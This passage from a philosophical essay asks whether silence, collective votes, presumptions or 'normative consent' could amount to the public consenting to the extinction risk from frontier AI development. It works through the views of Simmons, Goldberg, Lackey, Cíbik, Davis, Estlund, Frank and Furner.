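Collective consent would make silence much less important. If a country voted on whether to accept the risk, the result would rest on the votes cast and the authority of the procedure. Someone who stayed at home would be in the same position as someone who voted and lost, and nobody would have to treat her silence as agreement. Wong mentions consent by groups as a promising idea but says it remains controversial whether it is genuine consent and what would justify it. One reason for doubt is Simmons's view that a majority's authority over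 the minority seems to rest on their earlier personal agreement.

It is also unclear which group should decide. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and American companies build most of the leading models. An American referendum could give those companies permission from Americans, but not from Brazilians or Indonesians, who would face the same danger. A worldwide vote would include them, but if 60% of people accepted the risk, more than three billion would still not have accepted it.

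The view that no majority may gamble with a minority's lives is hard to reconcile with how countries go to war. Parliaments send conscripts to their deaths and have accepted the danger of nuclear retaliation for everyone at home, including citizens who voted against the government. People who accept those decisions usually do so because the government answers to voters and has some duty to protect them. Neither is true of a private company, so a defender of collective consent needs a public body to make the decision. Wong describes a similar proposal for geoengineering, in which legitimate institutions representing all the affected people would decide while respecting their moral rights, but no institution represents everyone whom AI might kill.

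Countries could adopt a blocking threshold for AI like the one in the ship-safety treaty, though perhaps much lower. They couldn't copy the treaty's exemption for governments that object, which was the part that made its procedure look like consent.

### A risk that nobody can refuse alone

Many arrangements that give weight to silence treat each person separately. A Welshman who opts out of organ donation is not treated as a donor, whatever his neighbours have decided. If he does nothing, he can reasonably believe that opting out would have changed what happens to his own body, so his silence can satisfy Huemer's rule about imposition. A landowner in a class action can likewise return the opt-out form and keep her right to sue.

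By contrast, the worst risks of frontier AI are indivisible. If two of the three passengers in Häggström's taxi tell the driver to jump the gap, he can't leave the third behind. Likewise, an objector who has never used a chatbot would die in an AI catastrophe alongside the enthusiasts. Huemer's rule would be satisfied only if each person could believe that her own objection would prevent the arrangement from being imposed on her. Because the risk is indivisible, one objection would then have to stop it for everyone, which brings back the universal veto.

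An older example of this kind of risk is the first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945. Häggström recounts that some of the physicists worried beforehand that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the possibility and thought it very unlikely, though they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in secret, so nobody outside the project could have objected. If it had been public, objections from people in Argentina would have been just as relevant as those from people in New Mexico.

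A defender of AI could point out that its benefits may be indivisible too. If a veto stopped the work, a woman dying of a disease that AI might have cured would be harmed by someone else's refusal, and nobody would have asked her either. Her position differs from the objectors', because she loses the chance of a cure, while they are exposed to a new danger that the developers have created. Her loss is a serious consideration for a government or an electorate weighing the decision, but it has no bearing on whether people who stayed silent have consented.

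Children are the clearest case. More than two billion people are under 18, and the youngest can't understand a warning about AI, let alone object to the risk. Parents consent to risks on their children's behalf, but within limits. American rules on medical research generally let a parent enrol a healthy child in a study that offers the child no benefit only if the risk is minimal. A parent could argue that advanced AI could bring her child great benefits, such as a longer life. That might justify accepting some risk for her own child, but she has no authority to accept it for other people's children, whose parents may object.

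## Accounts on which silence counts for more

A mother who has said nothing about AI cannot have accepted the risk for other people's children, and on Simmons's view she may not have accepted it for herself either. He counts silence as consent only after a clear call for objections, with a known deadline and a safe, easy way to answer. In everyday life, people infer agreement from silence under much looser conditions. If a man says over breakfast that the car needs a new battery and his wife keeps eating, he assumes she agrees, though he never asked for objections.

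Simmons may therefore be asking too much. Some philosophers give silence more weight than he does, and one would bind even people who openly refused. But a defender of the developers needs an account that permits imposing a risk, and not all of these philosophers offer one.

### Silence in conversation

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks the husband is entitled to his assumption. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) sets out the principle Goldberg defends in his book *Conversational Pressure* (2020). In a conversation, a speaker is entitled by default to expect that a listener who is plainly silent after an assertion has not rejected it. Goldberg also defends stronger versions, on which the speaker is entitled to expect that the listener has accepted the assertion and, if they are seriously exchanging information, that she believes it. The speaker loses this entitlement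 when there is good evidence that something else explains the silence.

His argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is cooperative and that people contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. A listener who disagrees but says nothing is not doing her part, and she may mislead the others about her opinion and perhaps about the facts. In Klieber's example, Charly tells Burcu, a fellow fan of the band Queen, that "Killer Queen" was its best-selling single. Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody", and Charly can expect a correction. Anyone who knows how conversation works can foresee that others will take silence as acceptance. Goldberg adds that many people already take it that way, and lists ten languages, from Latin to Icelandic, that have a proverb to that effect.

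On this account nobody has to call for objections or set a deadline, and the listener need not intend to agree. Simmons's conditions 4 and 5 serve only as grounds for exceptions. The default lapses, for example, if the listener is in a huge crowd or if objecting would have serious consequences for her. It also lapses if the matter is too trivial to argue about, or if the speaker is a stranger on a train who won't stop talking, because that isn't a cooperative exchange.

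Lackey, in *Silence and Objecting*, replies that these cases are too common to count as exceptions. Parents let things pass so that their teenagers will listen when it matters. Prisoners don't contradict guards. Some people are shy, and others belong to cultures in which silence can mean agreement or disagreement. Many are tired or thinking about a deadline. The speaker usually can't tell which explanation is right, and Lackey says she hardly knows when her own family members are preoccupied. A default should describe the normal case, and she doubts that silence normally means acceptance.

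Lackey also argues that people's duty to object depends on their position. A tenured professor who hears a sexist remark has a stronger duty to object than his junior colleague does, because people are more likely to listen to him and he has less to lose. She cites an experiment in which Kevin Munger used Twitter accounts to rebuke people for posting racist slurs. They used significantly fewer slurs when the rebuke seemed to come from a white man with many followers. If she is right, we should infer more from an eminent computer scientist's silence about AI than from that of a night cleaner, who might reasonably think that nobody wants her opinion.

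Goldberg accepts in *Silence Misinterpreted* that silence under oppression typically reflects many things other than acceptance. He still keeps the default of treating silence as acceptance, partly because it helps explain how silencing wrongs people, since others may take their enforced silence for agreement. Tanesini, in *Speech in non-ideal conditions*, objects that a norm of this kind promotes silencing. Klieber argues that silence sometimes communicates dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies, so people have to work out its meaning case by case.

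### Whether a company's statement is part of a conversation

Even if Goldberg is right about conversations, most of what AI companies say to the public isn't part of one. Someone who reads an OpenAI blog post is not "manifestly silent" towards a company that doesn't know she exists. She also belongs to a far larger group than any Goldberg had in mind, so his own exceptions would cover her.

Some of the developers' statements occur in conversations. If Sam Altman tells a podcast host that the industry may have to slow down, and the host moves on, Altman would be entitled on Goldberg's account to presume that the host doesn't reject the claim. The same goes for a senator who questions Altman at a hearing. But millions of people may hear the exchange without taking part. Social media comes closer to a conversation with the public, because anyone can reply to a post, though nobody expects all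 of an executive's followers to do so.

Goldberg's principle also concerns assertions, and silence after an assertion is at most a sign that the listener thinks it true. Somebody who says nothing when Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10% may have accepted his estimate, but that is not consent to the risk, just as a passenger who believes the pilot's announcement that an engine is on fire has not agreed to the fire. Believing the warning gives the listener a reason to object to what the developers are doing.

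A developer could instead assert, for example, "You don't mind us taking this risk". If he said this to someone in person and she didn't object, Goldberg would allow him to presume that she didn't mind. Her silence would still be evidence only of her attitude, and he would have to say it in person to a great many people.

### The absence of active dissent

Philosophers writing about political legitimacy usually give little weight to tacit consent. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, thinks they dismiss it too quickly because they treat living in a country as the sign of consent, as Locke and Plato's Socrates did. He defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent and argues that, so defined, it can be a key ingredient of legitimacy.

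In a short essay on why protests work, Cíbik explains that a government depends on its citizens' trust and cooperation as well as on a constitution, laws and regular elections. When a substantial part of the population moves from tacit consent to active dissent, the government becomes less legitimate even though the law hasn't changed. In a conference paper, *Democratic legitimacy and social discontent*, he argues that even free and fair elections can fail to produce a legitimate government if the public doesn't accept the political system at least minimally.

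Over about a year in 1980 and 1981, for example, some ten million Poles, more than a quarter of the population, joined Solidarity, a trade union independent of the communist state. The government kept its legal powers but could no longer plausibly claim that Poles accepted it.

This account does not require anyone to ask the Poles anything or give them a period for objecting, so conditions 1 to 3 do not apply. Cíbik's account also concerns the population as a whole, so one citizen who rejects her government does not make it illegitimate, and she still has to live under it. Simmons would say that she has not consented, and Cíbik could agree without changing his view of the government.

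But people may be quiet because they are afraid, as in Pettit's example of North Korea. If the absence of dissent were enough, its government would score very well on this ingredient of legitimacy. A defender of the account would do better to count only the absence of dissent among people who are free to express it, but this brings back conditions 4 and 5.

It is doubtful that the account could extend from governments to companies. Companies do depend on public cooperation. Mining firms talk of a "social licence to operate", meaning that local people put up with the mine, and an AI company that lost the public's trust could lose customers, staff and sites for its data centres. But for Cíbik the absence of dissent is only one of several elements, and companies lack the others, since no constitution gives them power over the public and nobody elects them. A better argument is that a legitimate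 government has allowed the companies to proceed, but this works only for that government's own citizens, and it rests on the government's authority rather than on anybody's silence about AI.

AI faces active dissent in the form of open letters, a lawsuit and protests, but the test in Cíbik's account depends on how much active dissent there is. Only a tiny share of Americans can have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, and the many who would tell a pollster that they want a ban or a suspension are hardly dissenting actively. If the account applied to AI companies, they would probably pass its test at present, but they would gain only a kind of legitimacy, and only while dissent remained small.

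### A presumption that people can rebut

Davis stays closer to Simmons, because he holds that tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent. He defends this as a lawyer's reading of Locke, on which people give express consent chiefly by seeking to vote, and everyone else may be presumed to consent until there is evidence against it. He concedes that Locke's theory, on this reading, fails all four tests that philosophers commonly set for theories of the duty to obey the law, and he concludes that philosophers should relax the tests.

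Presumptions are common in law. They change who has to prove something, but not the facts themselves. English courts, for example, will normally presume that a man is dead if nobody has known him to be alive for seven years. His family has to prove only that he is missing, and anyone who thinks he is alive must produce evidence, which could be the man himself appearing in court.

Applied to AI, Davis's approach would presumably keep Simmons's conditions but shift the burden of proof. Simmons requires anyone who claims that silence was consent to show that every condition held, whereas under Davis's approach the silent person would have to show that one did not. She might say that she never heard the warning, that she would have lost her job for speaking, or that she signed a petition. Her simplest reply would be that nobody asked her. Since everyone else could say the same, a court that accepted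 this reply from one person would have no reason to presume that the rest consented.

It is also doubtful that the presumption would be reasonable. Courts presume the missing man dead because most people who disappear for that long have died. But if the Future of Life Institute's poll is even roughly right, most silent Americans probably oppose the work they would be presumed to accept.

Timing also matters. A man wrongly declared dead by a court can come home and correct the record, but someone wrongly presumed to accept a risk of extinction can correct the presumption only before the developer takes that risk. Hospitals in Wales deal with a similar problem by talking to the family before they remove any organs. A developer relying on the presumption would likewise have to give people enough time and an easy way to rebut it before acting. That would meet most of Simmons's conditions anyway.

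### When it would be wrong to refuse

A defender of the developers could admit that the public never agreed but argue that it should have. Estlund (2005) makes this type of argument in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*. In his example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says, and Joe refuses. If authority over a person requires his consent, Joe's refusal frees him from any duty to obey her. In Estlund's words, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible and concludes that Joe's refusal has no effect, so Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed.

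Estlund supports this with an argument from symmetry. Nearly everyone accepts that consent sometimes has no effect, for example when a person gives it under duress. Most people would add that an agreement to become a slave has no effect, however sincere. So consent can fail because of what the person agrees to, not only because it misrepresents what the person wants. Estlund sees no good reason why a refusal could not fail in the same way when refusing is wrong. He calls the resulting view "normative consent".

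Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. Suppose the attendant tells Joe to fetch bandages, and Joe correctly believes it would be wiser to look for fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should still fetch the bandages, unless the stakes are especially high, because the attendant is in charge. This is how he distinguishes obeying an authority from following good advice.

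None of Simmons's conditions applies here, and Estlund argues that nobody has to ask Joe. If a refusal would have had no moral effect, Joe loses nothing by not being asked. Silence therefore has no special importance on this account. If the account covered AI, a person who had signed every open letter would be in the same position as one who had never heard of the subject.

Estlund allows that some refusals stand even though they are wrong. If a friend has lent you his car several times and you refuse to lend him yours to go to the cinema, you behave badly, but he still may not take it. Nor may someone touch you without your consent, even if you ought to have given it. But a man who never lets his roommate play the stereo eventually loses his say in the matter. Estlund admits that he has no final rule for telling these cases apart, but he notes that overriding the first two refusals would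 let someone interfere with another person's property or body. Overriding Joe's refusal only puts him under a duty to obey, without letting anyone do anything to him.

Exposing someone to a risk of death surely belongs with the cases about property and bodies. If Estlund's tentative line is right, people who refused the risk from AI would be entitled to have their refusal respected even if they were wrong to refuse.

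### What would make it wrong to refuse the risk from AI

Someone who wanted to draw the line elsewhere would still have to show that refusing the risk is wrong, as it sometimes is. For example, a man who lives on the road to a hospital should not refuse to let ambulances speed past his house, although one might hit him. The chance is tiny, the patients need to arrive quickly, and there may be no safer way to get them there.

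A defender of frontier AI would similarly need to show either that the many experts who put the chance of disaster at 10% or more are badly wrong, or that the benefits are worth that much danger. He would also need to show that slower development could not bring nearly the same benefits more safely. And since the flight attendant's authority depends partly on her training, he would need to show that the developers are competent to manage the danger, which has been harder to show since the attack on Hugging Face.

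The benefits would also have to be of a kind that people have a duty to help provide. Estlund points out that even an enormously valuable project may not create such a duty. If a religion is true and a temple to its god would be a great good, its followers still can't order strangers to help build it, but a rescuer can order a bystander to help save a drowning man. Curing people who are dying now seems closer to the rescue, and general abundance closer to the temple. Even a duty to rescue has limits, since few people would blame a bystander who stayed on the shore because he had a one in ten chance of drowning. And someone who refuses a risk of human extinction is protecting other people as well as herself.

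Estlund's argument is more promising when applied to the developers, because it concerns authority, which a regulator needs in a way that a company does not. Suppose that governments set up a competent international body to supervise frontier AI, as 400 scientists proposed in October 2026, and that it ordered a company to halt a training run. If it would be wrong for the company to reject the body's authority, then on Estlund's account the company would have to comply even if it had never agreed to.

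Frank argues in *Against Normative Consent* that the account fails even for governments, because it faces a dilemma. If a person already has a duty to do exactly what she would be agreeing to, her agreement adds nothing. For example, people have a duty not to kill for pleasure whether or not they agree to it. If her duty is more general, she can choose how to fulfil it. Frank imagines neighbours who have each promised to lend the others a garden tool once a month. An owner has to lend something, but he may choose what, so no neighbour is entitled to his hedge trimmer.

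Frank says Joe's case faces the same dilemma. If obeying the attendant is the best way to help the injured, Joe already had a duty to obey her. If his duty is only to keep out of her way, he can do that without promising anything.

Estlund anticipated part of this, replying that the reasons for agreeing may not be enough to create authority by themselves. If a driver asks a passenger to follow reasonable requests about looking after the car, the passenger would be rude, and perhaps wrong, to refuse. On Estlund's view, the rudeness makes refusing wrong, and this gives the driver authority over such matters. It is hard to say which of them is right about the passenger, since a decent guest would probably follow the requests anyway.

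Frank's dilemma is hard to escape in the case of AI. Suppose everyone has a duty to help defeat disease. People could fulfil it by paying for medical research, volunteering for trials, or supporting narrower AI systems designed for biology, without accepting the risk from the most capable general-purpose models. If the duty were so specific that only accepting that risk would fulfil it, the duty would already justify the developers in going ahead, and they would not need to appeal to consent.

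### Tacit consent without obligation

Simmons concluded only that few citizens have tacitly consented to their governments, which leaves open the possibility that they could. James Furner goes further in *Tacit Consent Without Political Obligation* (2010), calling the theory that tacit consent obliges people to obey the law "not simply limited in application, but indefensible".

Furner's model, also set out in the Turkish version of his article, *Siyasi Yükümlülük Olmadan Zımni Rıza* (2020), comes from Roman law as the nineteenth-century German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny described it. An heir who begins to manage the estate thereby accepts the inheritance. A creditor who accepts interest for a future period thereby promises not to demand the loan back before that period ends. In each case the act already has one legal effect, and the unspoken declaration helps make that effect secure.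 A judge can infer the declaration only if the circumstances show that the person meant it, and a mistake or a protest rules it out.

This leads Furner to question the boardroom example. Attending mandatory meetings is already part of a director's job, so he thinks the directors cannot also have consented to attend on Tuesday. At most they consented to give the chairman the right to move the meeting. Furner also points out that directors owe their chairman a reply to his proposals, whereas passers-by owe no reply to a street vendor. The public likewise owes no reply to developers who address it.

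Furner's main objection is that a clear and free choice doesn't prove that somebody intended to consent. He imagines a state that offers generous payments and support to people who want to leave, then passes a law under which peaceful residence counts as consent to obey. Residents may know about the law and be free to go, yet stay for their jobs or friends without intending to take on an obligation. He thinks calling this consent is a fiction, and that fictional consent is a contradiction in terms. So no general category of behaviour can show that a whole population has consented.

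Simmons could accept much of this, because he too holds that consent must be intentional, in addition to his five conditions. Furner's view is harder to accept in the case of Raz's park visitors, who knew that entering would bind them to the park's rules but only wanted to enjoy the park.

Furner's model also allows a more precise answer to the claim that people accept AI risk by using chatbots. Someone who chooses a paid subscription tacitly agrees to pay, and that agreement helps to secure her access. Her access doesn't depend on whether she accepts a risk of extinction, so her use of the chatbot is no reason to infer that she does. A person might intend to accept the risk by using the chatbot or by saying nothing, but anyone claiming that the public had done so would have to examine each person's intentions.
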